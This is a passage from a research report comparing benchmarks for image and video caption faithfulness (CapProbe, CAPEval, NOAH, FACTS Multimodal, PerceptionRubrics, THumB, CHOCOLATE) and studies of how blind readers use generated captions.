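Each vision-language model then receives the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." The judge, Qwen3-32B, reads the caption and answers every question about the image. For each question, it chooses one of four answers or "Not mentioned / Cannot be determined".

Let M be the number of questions, C the number that the judge answers correctly and U the number for which it chooses the fifth option. The main scores are:

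overall accuracy = C ÷ M

effective accuracy = C ÷ (M − U)

coverage = (M − U) ÷ M

Effective accuracy is a kind of precision, but it applies only to the points that the questions raise. Coverage includes wrong answers, so a caption that gives the bus stop's route number as 41 instead of 14 still covers the route number. Multiplying effective accuracy by coverage cancels M − U and leaves C ÷ M:

overall accuracy = effective accuracy × coverage

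The judge found answers in GPT-4o's captions to 36.43% of the questions, and 94.46% of those answers were correct. That effective accuracy was the highest of the 13 models tested, but GPT-4o's overall accuracy, 94.46% × 36.43% = 34.41%, was the lowest.

The table shows seven of the models. The last column is the gap between coverage and overall accuracy, multiplied by the average number of questions per image.

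| Model | Effective accuracy | Coverage | Overall accuracy | Tokens per caption | Wrong answers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 36.4% | 34.4% | 173 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.9% | 50.5% | 47.5% | 222 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.4% | 58.3% | 54.4% | 349 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.7% | 59.4% | 55.1% | 409 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 93.0% | 65.7% | 61.1% | 553 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.3% | 66.3% | 61.9% | 409 | 3.3 |
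| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 561 | 3.7 |

Across all 13 models, effective accuracy stayed between about 93% and 94%, while coverage ranged from 36% to 74%, so the models differed mainly in how much they described. Models with similar accuracy can still make different numbers of errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions led to about two and a half times as many wrong answers per image as GPT-4o's, because they addressed twice as many questions.

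The narrow range of effective accuracy may also be partly an artefact. Some wrong answers come from faulty questions or from the judge misreading a caption, and these affect every model. Multiple choice can also cause false claims to be counted as omissions. Suppose the options for the route number are 14, 17, 41 and 74. A caption that gives 41 leads the judge to a wrong answer, but if the caption gives 50, which matches none of the options, the judge may well choose "Not mentioned". Huang and colleagues therefore describe effective accuracy and coverage as a proxy that depends on the judge, not as a validated way to tell hallucination from omission.

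### Caption length and other judges

Longer captions generally covered more, but less efficiently. GPT-5.5's captions supported about 16 correct answers per 100 tokens, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's about 9. However, Qwen3.5-122B's captions were about a third longer than Qwen3.5-397B's and covered slightly less.

*CapProbe* also weights every question equally, and one sample question is about the shape of a microphone's head. A model could miss many such questions and still write a useful caption.

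Huang and colleagues repeated the test on the three models with the highest overall accuracy, using two other judges:

| Overall accuracy | Qwen3-32B as judge | Qwen3-8B as judge | Llama-3.1-8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7% | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1% | 38.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61.9% | 38.1% | 73.1% |

The ranking stayed the same, but the choice of judge changed the scores far more than the choice of captioning model did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score differed by 35 points between judges, while the three models were at most seven points apart under any one judge. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how readily each judge chooses "Not mentioned". A judge that guesses instead is sometimes right by luck, which raises overall accuracy.

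*CapProbe* scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge. The test reports only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether effective accuracy and coverage would rank the models consistently. A judge that guesses more would raise coverage and probably lower effective accuracy.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage. It described the regions and helped write the questions, so the questions may favour the kinds of detail it tends to mention. Human checks can remove wrong answers but not this bias in the choice of questions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing with questions from other models.

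### CAPEval: checklists from human captions

*CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) bases its checklists on human-written captions instead. Annotators wrote a long caption for each of 300 images, and a second annotator reviewed each caption. One caption is 545 words long. The team then split the captions into 14,965 checklist items, about 50 per image. For a photograph of an amusement park, one item is "Is the roller coaster track described as being purple?"

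The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, sees the generated caption but not the image. It labels each item "yes" if the caption describes it correctly, "no" if the caption describes it incorrectly, and "not mentioned" if the caption leaves it out. From the number of items with each label, *CAPEval* computes two percentages:

coverage = 100 × (yes + no) ÷ (yes + no + not mentioned)

precision = 100 × yes ÷ (yes + no)

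As in *CapProbe*, coverage includes facts that the caption gets wrong.

Both scores varied widely across the models tested on the benchmark. Among ten open-weight models, coverage ranged from 41.2% to 68.5% and precision from 45.1% to 86.1%. The four proprietary models had higher coverage, from 72.8% to 80.2%, but their precision, from 79.0% to 82.5%, was below that of the best open-weight models. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest precision.

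Four models appear in both benchmarks, and the results differ considerably:

| Model | CapProbe coverage | CAPEval coverage | CapProbe effective accuracy | CAPEval precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 80.2% | 93.3% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 72.8% | 93.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.4% | 68.5% | 93.0% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 63.2% | 92.7% | 83.5% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest effective accuracy of the four models in *CapProbe* and the lowest precision in *CAPEval*. The benchmarks use different images and judges, which could explain part of the disagreement. The wording of the *CAPEval* items may also contribute. In one item, the judge must answer whether the caption mentions another person wearing a winter hat. If the caption leaves that person out, the literal answer is "no", but the correct label is "not mentioned". A judge that confuses these labels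 counts omissions as errors, which raises coverage and lowers precision. All four models have higher coverage and lower precision in *CAPEval* than in *CapProbe*, but this does not prove that the judge made this mistake. Having people check the judge's labels would help settle the question.

### Which fault matters more in training data?

Liu and colleagues also tested how coverage and precision relate to a caption's value as training data. Each of the ten open-weight models captioned the same pool of 1.2 million images. The team used these captions to train two kinds of model:

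- vision-language models, in two designs, which they tested on 16 benchmarks of image understanding;
- image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image, which they fine-tuned on 50,000 and 100,000 of the images and tested on three benchmarks.

Within each design, only the captions changed between runs. The team then fitted a linear regression to the ten results:

benchmark score = β₀ + β_C × coverage + β_P × precision + error

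Each coefficient estimates how much the benchmark score changes when one measure rises by a point and the other stays fixed. The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if there were none. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Trained model | Coverage coefficient | p-value for coverage | Precision coefficient | p-value for precision |
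|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: SigLIP and Qwen3-4B | 0.118 | 0.026 | not significant | 0.274 |
| Understanding: CLIP and Vicuna-7B | 0.215 | 0.047 | not significant | 0.445 |
| Generation: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | not significant | 0.322 | 0.189 | below 0.001 |
| Generation: Qwen-Image | not significant | 0.171 | 0.235 | below 0.001 |

Ten more points of coverage was associated with about one or two more points in image understanding, and ten more points of precision with about two more in image generation. One plausible explanation is that an image generator learns to draw whatever its captions mention, so it learns wrong associations from false captions. A vision-language model may benefit more from learning words for many parts of an image.

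The evidence is much stronger for image generation than for understanding. Each regression uses only ten captioning models, whose coverage and precision scores correlate at about 0.81, so the two effects are hard to separate. The p-values for coverage are only slightly below 0.05, and the study tested eight coefficients across the four designs, so one of these results could easily be due to chance.

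The generation result also depends partly on two unusual captioning models, both versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Their precision was about 50% or less, and the image generators trained on their captions scored far below the others. Without these two models, the link between precision and generation scores in the published averages is about 40% weaker.

Liu and colleagues also point out that a smaller captioning model can produce better training data than a larger one. Training on captions from the 1-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 led to better image understanding than training on those from the 8-billion-parameter version (58.5 against 57.3). But captions from the 38-billion-parameter version did better than either, at 58.8, and were also the best in the family for training image generators.

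A further regression used only hallucination benchmarks, including POPE. Neither precision (p = 0.124) nor coverage (p = 0.914) was significantly linked to performance on them, though *CAPEval* describes hallucination performance as dominated by precision. Ten captioning models are too few to show whether more precise captions make the trained models hallucinate less.

### Inventions that no question covers

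*CapProbe* and *CAPEval* don't penalize a caption for an invented object that the checklist doesn't cover. The table applies the *CAPEval* formulas to four captions of the bus stop, using the original list of eight facts. The last column shows ordinary precision, which counts every claim in the caption.

| Caption | CAPEval coverage | CAPEval precision | Precision over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
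| Four true claims | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus a dog on the bench | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| The same, plus a dog, a taxi and a balloon | 50% | 100% | 57% |
| Four true claims, plus the wrong route number | 62.5% | 80% | 80% |

The wrong route number lowers *CAPEval* precision because the route number is on the list. The dog, the taxi and the balloon have no effect because they are not on it, so a caption with three invented objects gets a better precision score than one with a single misread number. Effective accuracy in *CapProbe* has the same weakness.

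Writing more questions about what is in the picture does not solve this. *CapProbe* has 74 questions per image, but each concerns a region that exists. An evaluator would also need questions about what is absent, such as "What is on the bench?", with "nothing" as the correct answer, to catch the dog. *CaptionQA* includes a hallucination category among its questions about photographs, and POPE's adversarial objects show how to choose likely inventions. But the person or model writing the checklist has to anticipate each invention, and a caption might add anything.

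The risk grows if developers train a captioning model to maximise a checklist score. In *CapProbe*, a wrong answer and an omission both contribute zero to overall accuracy, so guessing at a detail can raise the score but not lower it. Inventing objects outside the checklist doesn't lower the score either.

### NOAH: both directions, for video

In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked video descriptions for both invented and omitted events, to find out whether models make these errors to turn a video into a coherent story. They took 1,000 videos with annotated events and inserted a clip from another video at the start, middle or end. The clip was very similar, moderately similar or dissimilar to the original, which gave nine versions of each video and 9,000 in total.

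GPT-4o, the judge, evaluates each caption twice. To find hallucinations, it extracts the events from the caption and looks for each one among the annotated events. To find omissions, it takes the annotated events and looks for each one in the caption. *NOAH* computes these rates for every caption and averages them:

event hallucination rate = hallucinated events ÷ all events in the caption

event omission rate = omitted original events ÷ all original events

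A third rate measures how often captions omit the inserted event. An invented event raises *NOAH*'s hallucination rate even if no annotation mentions anything like it, whereas *CapProbe* and *CAPEval* miss such events. However, *NOAH* ignores static objects, colours and on-screen text. If a caption said that a dog jumped onto the bench, the judge should count a hallucination, but it would probably ignore a dog that was sitting there.

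The table gives results for five models. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models answered yes-or-no questions about whether an event occurred. A model got credit only if it answered correctly about both a real event and an absent one.

| Model | Hallucinated events | Omitted original events | Omitted inserted events | Correct pairs of yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
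| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% | 15.3% | 19.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 26.3% | 40.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 22.3% | 20.2% | 33.0% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.3% | 37.3% | 35.1% | 97.0% |
| Video-LLaVA | 52.4% | 78.2% | 85.9% | 29.0% |

The two versions of Qwen2.5-VL have the same hallucination rate, but the smaller one omits nearly twice as many original events. A single score would obscure that difference. As with CHAIR, rates per caption are much higher than rates per event. Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated about one event in ten, but 44.2% of its captions contained at least one.

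The hallucination rates may be too high, because the judge compares captions with the annotations without seeing the video. The videos last 199 seconds on average and have about six annotated events each, so a caption can easily mention a real event that the annotators left out.

Lee and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4o. Across the 15 models and all the measures, the two judges' scores correlated at about 0.98, but the order of some closely scored models depended on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, 44.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's captions contained a hallucination, compared with 49.4% of GPT-4o's. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the order reversed, with rates of 47.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41.4% for GPT-4o.

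The evidence that storytelling causes the errors is weaker than the evidence that the errors occur. In a controlled test of three models, inserting a clip raised the hallucination rate by a relative 3% to 8%. The models also omitted the clip's event more often when the clip was part of a longer video than when it was shown alone. But they saw eight frames of the clip when it was alone and only one when it was part of the longer video, so they may have omitted the event because they saw too few frames.

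*NOAH* shows the same problem in video that the clock example shows in photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97% of the question pairs correctly but left the inserted event out of 35% of its captions. A developer who chose a model by its yes-or-no answers would prefer it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although its captions omit inserted events nearly twice as often and hallucinate events more than twice as often.

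## Deciding which facts matter: rubrics and readers' ratings

*CapProbe* and *CAPEval* weight every checklist item equally. A description of the bus stop loses as much for getting the shelter's colour wrong as for getting the route number wrong, although only the second could put someone on the wrong bus. To weight errors by their seriousness, an evaluator has to decide how much each fact matters. Two recent benchmarks do this with rubrics, which list the criteria for a single picture and mark some facts as essential. Studies of readers, including blind readers, suggest that which facts are essential also depends on where the picture appears and what the reader wants from it.

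### FACTS Multimodal: essential facts and contradictions

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents four tests of whether models write accurate text. One of them, FACTS Multimodal, has 1,522 questions about images. Some require a description, and others require the model to read a chart, identify an object or reason about a scene. For each question, people listed relevant facts and marked a fact as essential if a satisfactory answer must contain it.

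A judge model then gives two verdicts on each response:

- coverage: whether the response includes the essential facts;
- no contradiction: whether the response is free of claims that conflict with the listed facts, the image or common knowledge.

A response counts as accurate only if it passes on both.

Under these rules, a response can omit every non-essential fact without penalty, but it fails if it contradicts one. In one example, the model had to describe a mural of the letters A to I, with the last two in yellow to spell "HI". Its response covered all four essential facts but failed because it got a non-essential one wrong. It placed the artist's signature inside the mural in white, when the signature is below the mural in black.

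The table gives results for six of the 15 models, as of December 2025.

| Model | Essential facts covered | No contradiction | Accurate (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.3% | 65.0% | 41.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 51.1% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

Each accuracy score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The Gemini models covered more of the essential facts, while the GPT models contradicted the facts less often. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses that covered the essential facts, 31% failed because of a contradiction. The score combines faithfulness with general knowledge, so some failures have little to do with reading the picture. For example, one question asks when a locomotive was introduced, which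 a photograph of it doesn't show.

The judge also makes many mistakes. People agreed with it 63% of the time when it reported a contradiction and 65% of the time when it decided that a response did not cover the essential facts. The full set of agreement figures implies that the judge found contradictions in about 35% of cases, compared with 28% for people. It passed about 44% of responses on coverage, compared with 56% for people. The judge is stricter than people on both counts, so the models are probably somewhat more accurate than the table suggests.

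The test may be too lenient about omissions. For the comparison with people, Cheng and colleagues set the coverage threshold at half of the essential facts. If the leaderboard uses the same threshold, a response can omit one essential fact in three and still pass, even if that fact is the notice that the bus stop is closed.

### PerceptionRubrics: one failed fact sets the score to zero

In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) score much more strictly, giving zero to any description that fails a single essential criterion. They argue that people treat one wrong digit in a financial table as a failure, whereas averaging over many facts hides it.

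The benchmark has 1,038 detailed images, including street scenes, artworks, documents, charts and screenshots, and 10,718 criteria. Each image has about four essential criteria and six finer ones. To write the finer criteria, Gemini 3 Pro compared several models' descriptions with a reference caption and looked for common or serious mistakes. Some of these criteria forbid an invention, for example by requiring that the description not mention any people. These catch inventions that an ordinary checklist would miss, but only if one of the compared models had made them.

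The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the description without the image and marks each criterion as passed or failed. If the description does not mention a required fact, the judge marks it as failed, just as if the description had got it wrong. The score for an image is:

G = 1 if the description passes every essential criterion, and 0 otherwise

score = G × (finer criteria passed ÷ all finer criteria)

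G is the "gate". Suppose the essential criteria for the bus stop are that people are waiting, it is raining, the route number is 14, and the stop is closed. The five finer criteria are that there are three people, the shelter is green, a bicycle leans against it, the clock reads ten past eight, and the description does not mention a dog.

| Description | Essential criteria passed | Finer criteria passed | Plain average | Gated score |
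|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the bicycle and the clock, and invents a dog | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 67% | 40% |
| Omits only the closure | 3 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 89% | 0% |
| Omits the closure and gives the route number as 41 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 78% | 0% |

The plain average ranks the first description last, although it is the only one that would stop someone from waiting for a bus that never comes. The gate ranks it first. But the gate also gives the other two descriptions the same score, because further errors don't lower a description's score once it has failed one essential criterion. And the first description loses credit for only one finer criterion by inventing a dog, because failing a finer criterion can't close the gate.

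The gate is hard to pass because the probabilities multiply. If a model gets each of four essential facts right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

The next table compares this rule with one that allows a single miss.

| Chance of getting each fact right | All four right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 65% |
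| 90% | 66% | 95% |
| 95% | 81% | 99% |
| 99% | 96% | 99.9% |

### What the gated scores show

ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite scored highest of the 25 models, at 70.07%, just ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 69.88%. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 12.59%. It may have scored low largely because it leaves facts out. *PerceptionRubrics* counts an unmentioned fact as a failure, and GPT-4o also had the lowest coverage in *CapProbe*.

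Wei and colleagues point out that models pass most essential criteria individually but pass the gate much less often. They call this the "reliability gap" and interpret it as a lack of consistent perception. The arithmetic above is a simpler explanation. The third column of the table below shows how often each model would pass the gate if its errors were independent and every image had the average of 3.9 essential criteria.

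| Model | Essential criteria passed | Expected gate pass rate | Actual gate pass rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 95.6% | 84% | 83% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.7% | 84% | 84% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 77% | 80% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 25% | 32% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.0% | 19% | 26% | 8.4% |

The best models pass the gate about as often as they would if their errors were independent. Weaker models pass it more often than that, probably because their errors cluster in the hardest images. The gap therefore comes mostly from multiplying probabilities, and does not show that models have particular trouble combining facts they can recognise separately. It still matters to readers who need all four facts to be right.

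To show that the scores match human judgment, Wei and colleagues compared them with Vision Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between models' responses to images. For five models with scores on both, Pearson's correlation was 0.916 and the rankings were identical. Two random rankings of five models would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching, so the benchmark probably measures something that people value.

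However, this is weak evidence for the gate. Ranking the same five models by the share of finer criteria they pass, with no gate, gives the same order. The models also differ widely in ability, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, which makes them easy to rank. Vision Arena compares whole models, so it cannot show whether people would reject an individual description because of one missing fact.

### Objections to a hard gate

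A gate magnifies the judge's errors as well as the model's. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 2% of correctly stated essential facts. A plain average would fall by about two points, but a perfect description with four essential facts would have an 8% chance of scoring zero. The judge's errors make up a larger share of the recorded failures for the best models, which make few errors. Seed-2.0-Lite failed only 4.4% of the essential criteria, so a 2% judge error rate would account for nearly half of its recorded failures.

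Wei and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, by rescoring three of the models with GPT-5.5. The models stayed in the same order, and GPT-OSS-120B's scores were about 6% lower. But the three models' scores were far apart (roughly 70%, 52% and 36%), so even a much worse judge could have kept them in order. A better test would be to have people check a sample of the judge's decisions on essential criteria.

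To produce the references, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8 each described every image, then ranked and rewrote the descriptions for up to two rounds. If their rankings did not agree on the best description, the team discarded the image. This removes many errors, but probably also some of the images that are hardest for current models. If all three models make the same mistake, only the human check that follows can catch it. The references average 770 words, and the paper describes this check as "lightweight" in the main text but "meticulous" in an appendix.

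The annotators found some subtle errors in the references. One reference described the dust behind a racing car as part of its bodywork, and another placed a pig outside a pen when it was standing in the doorway. When annotators could not make out an object, they preferred to delete it from the reference, so the criteria may also omit facts that are hard to see.

Models related to those that helped write the references may have an advantage, since Seed and Gemini models took the top four places. But GPT-5.5 scored only 55.23%, even though GPT-5.2 also helped write the references.

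Gemini 3 Pro also chose the essential facts, following different instructions for each type of image. For natural scenes, it had to replace "Golden Retriever" with "dog" and ignore most colours. For screenshots, it had to require the exact text of important labels and look for details such as which tab is selected. Seed-2.0-Lite scored 79% on natural scenes and 59% on screenshots. Wei and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that models struggle with dense interfaces, but the criteria for screenshots are also stricter. The instructions for natural scenes may not suit every reader either, since someone looking through photographs of dogs to adopt may consider the breed and colour essential.

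### Graded ratings: THumB

Human raters can judge how serious an error is without a fixed list. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a rating method called THumB and applied it to 500 COCO images. Each image had one human-written caption and four by different models. Four of the paper's authors rated the captions without knowing their source.

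They rated each caption from 1 to 5 on "precision", meaning how accurate it is, and on "recall", meaning how much of the important information it includes. Unlike precision and coverage elsewhere, these ratings are not shares of counted facts. The total score is the average of the two ratings, minus any penalties for poor grammar, needless length or offensive descriptions of people.

The scale distinguishes small errors from large ones. A caption that calls a red suitcase pink gets 4 for precision, but one that calls an otter a dog and mentions one frisbee instead of two gets 3. Recall also reflects importance, so the raters did not lower it when a caption left out details that a reader would assume anyway, such as the red colour of a double-decker bus.

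Before rating recall, raters correct any errors they have already counted under precision, so that they don't penalise the same mistake twice. For recall, they treat the caption "A dog playing with a frisbee on the ground" as if it mentioned an otter and two frisbees, and give it 4. Otherwise, the caption would lose points for mentioning a dog and again for not mentioning the otter. Without this rule, an empty sentence such as "there is something on something" could score about as well as a detailed caption that gets the animal wrong. With the rule, the empty sentence gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall, for an overall score of 3, while "a dog on the beach with two pink and yellow frisbees" gets 3 and 5, for an overall score of 4. Raters cannot correct a wholly invented object, because nothing in the image corresponds to it.

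*PerceptionRubrics* has no such rule. If one criterion requires a cat and another forbids a dog, a description that calls the cat a dog fails both.

The table gives average ratings alongside two automatic scores.

| Captions by | Precision (1–5) | Recall (1–5) | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.82 | 4.35 | 111.5 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 141.8 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 138.4 | 0.779 |
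| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 110.7 | 0.746 |

People's captions were better on precision and especially recall, yet CIDEr scored them far below VinVL-large's. For a photograph of a broken fire hydrant whose spray makes a rainbow, two models described the hydrant and the water accurately but left out the rainbow. They each got 5 for precision and 3 for recall, and their CIDEr scores were 139.2 and 205.2. A person's caption that included the rainbow got 5 for both but scored only 120.5 on CIDEr. In many of these cases, the missing fact is what makes the picture unusual, and models that have learned common caption patterns are most likely to leave it out.

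The ratings also help explain what CLIPScore is sensitive to. Across individual captions, it correlated more strongly with recall (0.28) than with precision (0.17), while CIDEr correlated more strongly with precision (0.21) than with recall (0.11). Neither metric is a good substitute for rating both precision and recall.

The raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall. But the second rater checked and revised the first rater's scores instead of scoring from scratch, which probably raised the agreement. All the raters could see the images and knew the study's purpose. Their ratings show what careful sighted people consider important, which may differ from what a blind reader needs.

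### Blind readers and wrong captions

The harm from an error depends partly on whether the reader can detect it. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first observed six blind Twitter users as they read 14 tweets with automatic captions. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out important information and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong, and phrases such as "I'm not really confident" marked the doubtful ones.

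The participants still believed many of the wrong captions. When a caption did not fit its tweet, they tended to invent an explanation instead of doubting the caption. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick. One participant suggested that an older man on a skateboard would make sense of the tweet. This participant had said she always checked a photo with her daughter before sharing it, but admitted she would probably have shared this one.

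A second study tested whether different wording would make people more sceptical. MacLeod and colleagues recruited 100 blind or visually impaired Twitter users online and showed each ten captioned tweets. Half of the wordings stressed that the caption was probably right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and half that it could be wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). In each half, some used numbers and others used words.

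The participants generally trusted the captions, with an average rating of 3.9 out of 5. For the four captions that clashed with their tweets, all at least partly wrong, the wording made some difference:

| Rating | Wording stresses being right | Wording stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in clashing captions (1–3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Clashing captions helped me understand the image (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
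| Matching captions helped me understand the image (1–5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Whether the hedges used numbers or words made no significant difference. The effects are small, and the statistical tests appear to treat each person's four ratings as coming from four different people, which overstates the certainty. Still, the results suggest that hedges can help readers decide how much to rely on a claim. An evaluator who rewrites every hedged claim as a plain assertion, as the *IntroConformal* prompt requires, cannot measure this benefit. The hedges also have to be accurate, but one caption in the study reported a 98% chance of a horse in a picture of an alligator.

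The captions came from 2016 software, and current models rarely make such absurd mistakes. But readers have even less reason to doubt a plausible error than a skateboarder in a political tweet. The 2025 survey by Garg and colleagues and the 2026 interviews in *More Than Just Access* suggest that blind readers still have few ways to catch such errors.

Readers also disagree about how to balance omissions against errors. One participant in the first study by MacLeod and colleagues preferred shorter captions that she could rely on. Another still wanted more information after learning how wrong some captions had been, because he could decide for himself whether to trust it. Any single score that combines omissions and errors will therefore suit some readers better than others.

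### The same image in different articles

A reader's needs also depend on why the picture is there. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, give the example of a park with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in the foreground. An accurate description of the gazebo's shape and roof works well in a Wikipedia article about gazebos but is nearly useless in one about sculpture.

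To study this, they paired 18 images with 17 Wikipedia articles so that each image appeared in three articles. A photograph of a church, for example, accompanied articles on building materials, roofs and Christian crosses. Crowd workers wrote 272 descriptions for these pairings, averaging 25 words each. Then 59 sighted people rated the descriptions, first without seeing the image and then with it. Sixteen blind or low-vision people rated 68 of the descriptions, each of which received four ratings. The ratings ran from 1 to 5 and covered overall quality, how well the reader could imagine the image, whether the description included the relevant details, and whether it included irrelevant ones.

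Kreiss and colleagues found that a description's relevance to the article predicted blind and low-vision participants' overall ratings about as well as how easily they could imagine the image. In a regression on those ratings, relevance had a coefficient of 0.44 and imaginability 0.42. If context did not matter, imaginability alone should have been enough to predict the ratings. The sighted participants' ratings showed the same pattern.

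The two groups' ratings were correlated on every question, which suggests that sighted raters can partly stand in for blind ones if they also see the article. Blind and low-vision participants tended to rate longer descriptions higher, although popular guidelines often recommend brevity. Sighted participants showed no such preference. This does not show that blind readers want very long descriptions, since the longest in the study had 541 characters and blind participants gave higher overall ratings to descriptions with less irrelevant detail.

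Among the descriptions that people had written for the right image, CLIPScore showed almost no relation to these ratings. This is partly because it doesn't take the article as an input, so it has to give the gazebo description the same score in both settings. It did distinguish true descriptions from mismatched ones, averaging 0.73 for the correct image and 0.43 when the researchers shuffled the pairs.

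Kreiss and colleagues then added the article to the calculation. With vectors for the description (d), the image (v) and the article text (a), all scaled to length 1, their version is:

score = cos(d, a) + cos(d, v − a)

The first term raises a description's score for being close to the article's subject, and the second raises it for conveying what the image adds to the article. The table shows each version's correlation with overall ratings.

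| Raters | Ordinary CLIPScore | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| Blind or low vision | 0.075 | 0.201 |
| Sighted, before seeing the image | −0.013 | 0.238 |
| Sighted, after seeing the image | 0.139 | 0.331 |

All three correlations rose but remain low. With 68 descriptions, a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so only the last figure clearly differs from zero. CLIP's limit of 77 tokens also cuts off most of an article's text. The evidence from the ratings that context matters is much stronger than the evidence that this formula lets CLIPScore account for it.

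### Defining an omission

These studies suggest that evaluators cannot identify omissions from the picture alone, because a missing fact counts as an omission only if a particular reader needs it. Evaluators therefore have to specify the reader and the purpose before writing the checklist. Where the picture appears can change the consequences of a false claim, but not whether it is false.

The original caption of the bus stop mentions the three people, the rain, the green shelter and the bicycle, which are four of the eight listed facts. A passenger would need the route number and the closure notice, and the caption covers neither. For an article about how cyclists use bus shelters, the essential facts might be the shelter and the bicycle, and it covers both. Its plain coverage is 50% in both cases, but its coverage of the essential facts is 0% for the passenger and 100% for the article.

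An evaluator could therefore keep one list of facts for each picture and mark the essential ones separately for each use. FACTS Multimodal partly does this, because each list belongs to a specific question. *PerceptionRubrics* and THumB instead assume a general reader who wants to know what is in the picture. That assumption is reasonable for comparing models, but the resulting scores cannot show whether a description would work as alt text on a shopping page or in a news story.

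Blind and low-vision readers should help choose the essential facts for alt text, since sighted annotators may not know what these readers need. If the readers disagree, separate results for false claims and omissions are more useful than one combined score. A hard gate, which sets the score to zero if a description fails on an essential fact, makes most sense for a few facts that nearly all of these readers consider vital, such as what a can of food contains when someone in the household has an allergy. People should still check the judge's decisions on those facts, because a single mistake by the judge can wrongly set the score to zero.

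## Factual errors in chart captions: the CHOCOLATE study

The facts in a chart are easier to list than those in a photograph, because a chart is drawn from a table of numbers. A program can use that table to check any value, find the highest bar or work out whether a line rises or falls. Without the table, a careful reader can usually estimate the values from the axes.

Small errors also matter more in a chart caption. "Turnout rose" and "turnout fell" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word, so a word-overlap metric barely distinguishes them. The table can show which is correct, but its numbers alone can't confirm a caption's explanation of why turnout fell.

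For *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (2023), Huang, Zhou and colleagues had people check more than a thousand AI-written chart captions sentence by sentence. They named the resulting dataset CHOCOLATE. They use "factuality" to mean agreement with the chart, which this report calls faithfulness.

### Types of error

Huang and colleagues read roughly 50 generated captions and sorted the errors into types. They illustrate the types with a Pew Research Center chart of turnout among white, Hispanic and Asian voters in US midterm elections from 1986 to 2014.

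| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A number | Asian turnout was 20.4% in 1990. |
| Label | A name or category | Asians had the highest turnout throughout. |
| Trend | The direction of a change or comparison | Turnout increased overall. |
| Magnitude | The size of a change | Turnout fell sharply overall. |
| Out of context | The chart contains nothing about it | Vietnamese voters had the highest turnout among Asians. |
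| Nonsense | The text is broken or incoherent | The sentence breaks off into a string of symbols. |

The out-of-context example may be true, but the chart doesn't break Asian voters down into smaller groups. The error types are not always easy to tell apart. If a caption gives white voters' turnout as that of Asian voters, either the number or the name could count as the mistake, and people may disagree about when a fall is "sharp". Annotators also recorded grammatical errors, which the study doesn't count as factual errors. It does count nonsense as a factual error, so some of its error rates include broken output as well as misread charts.

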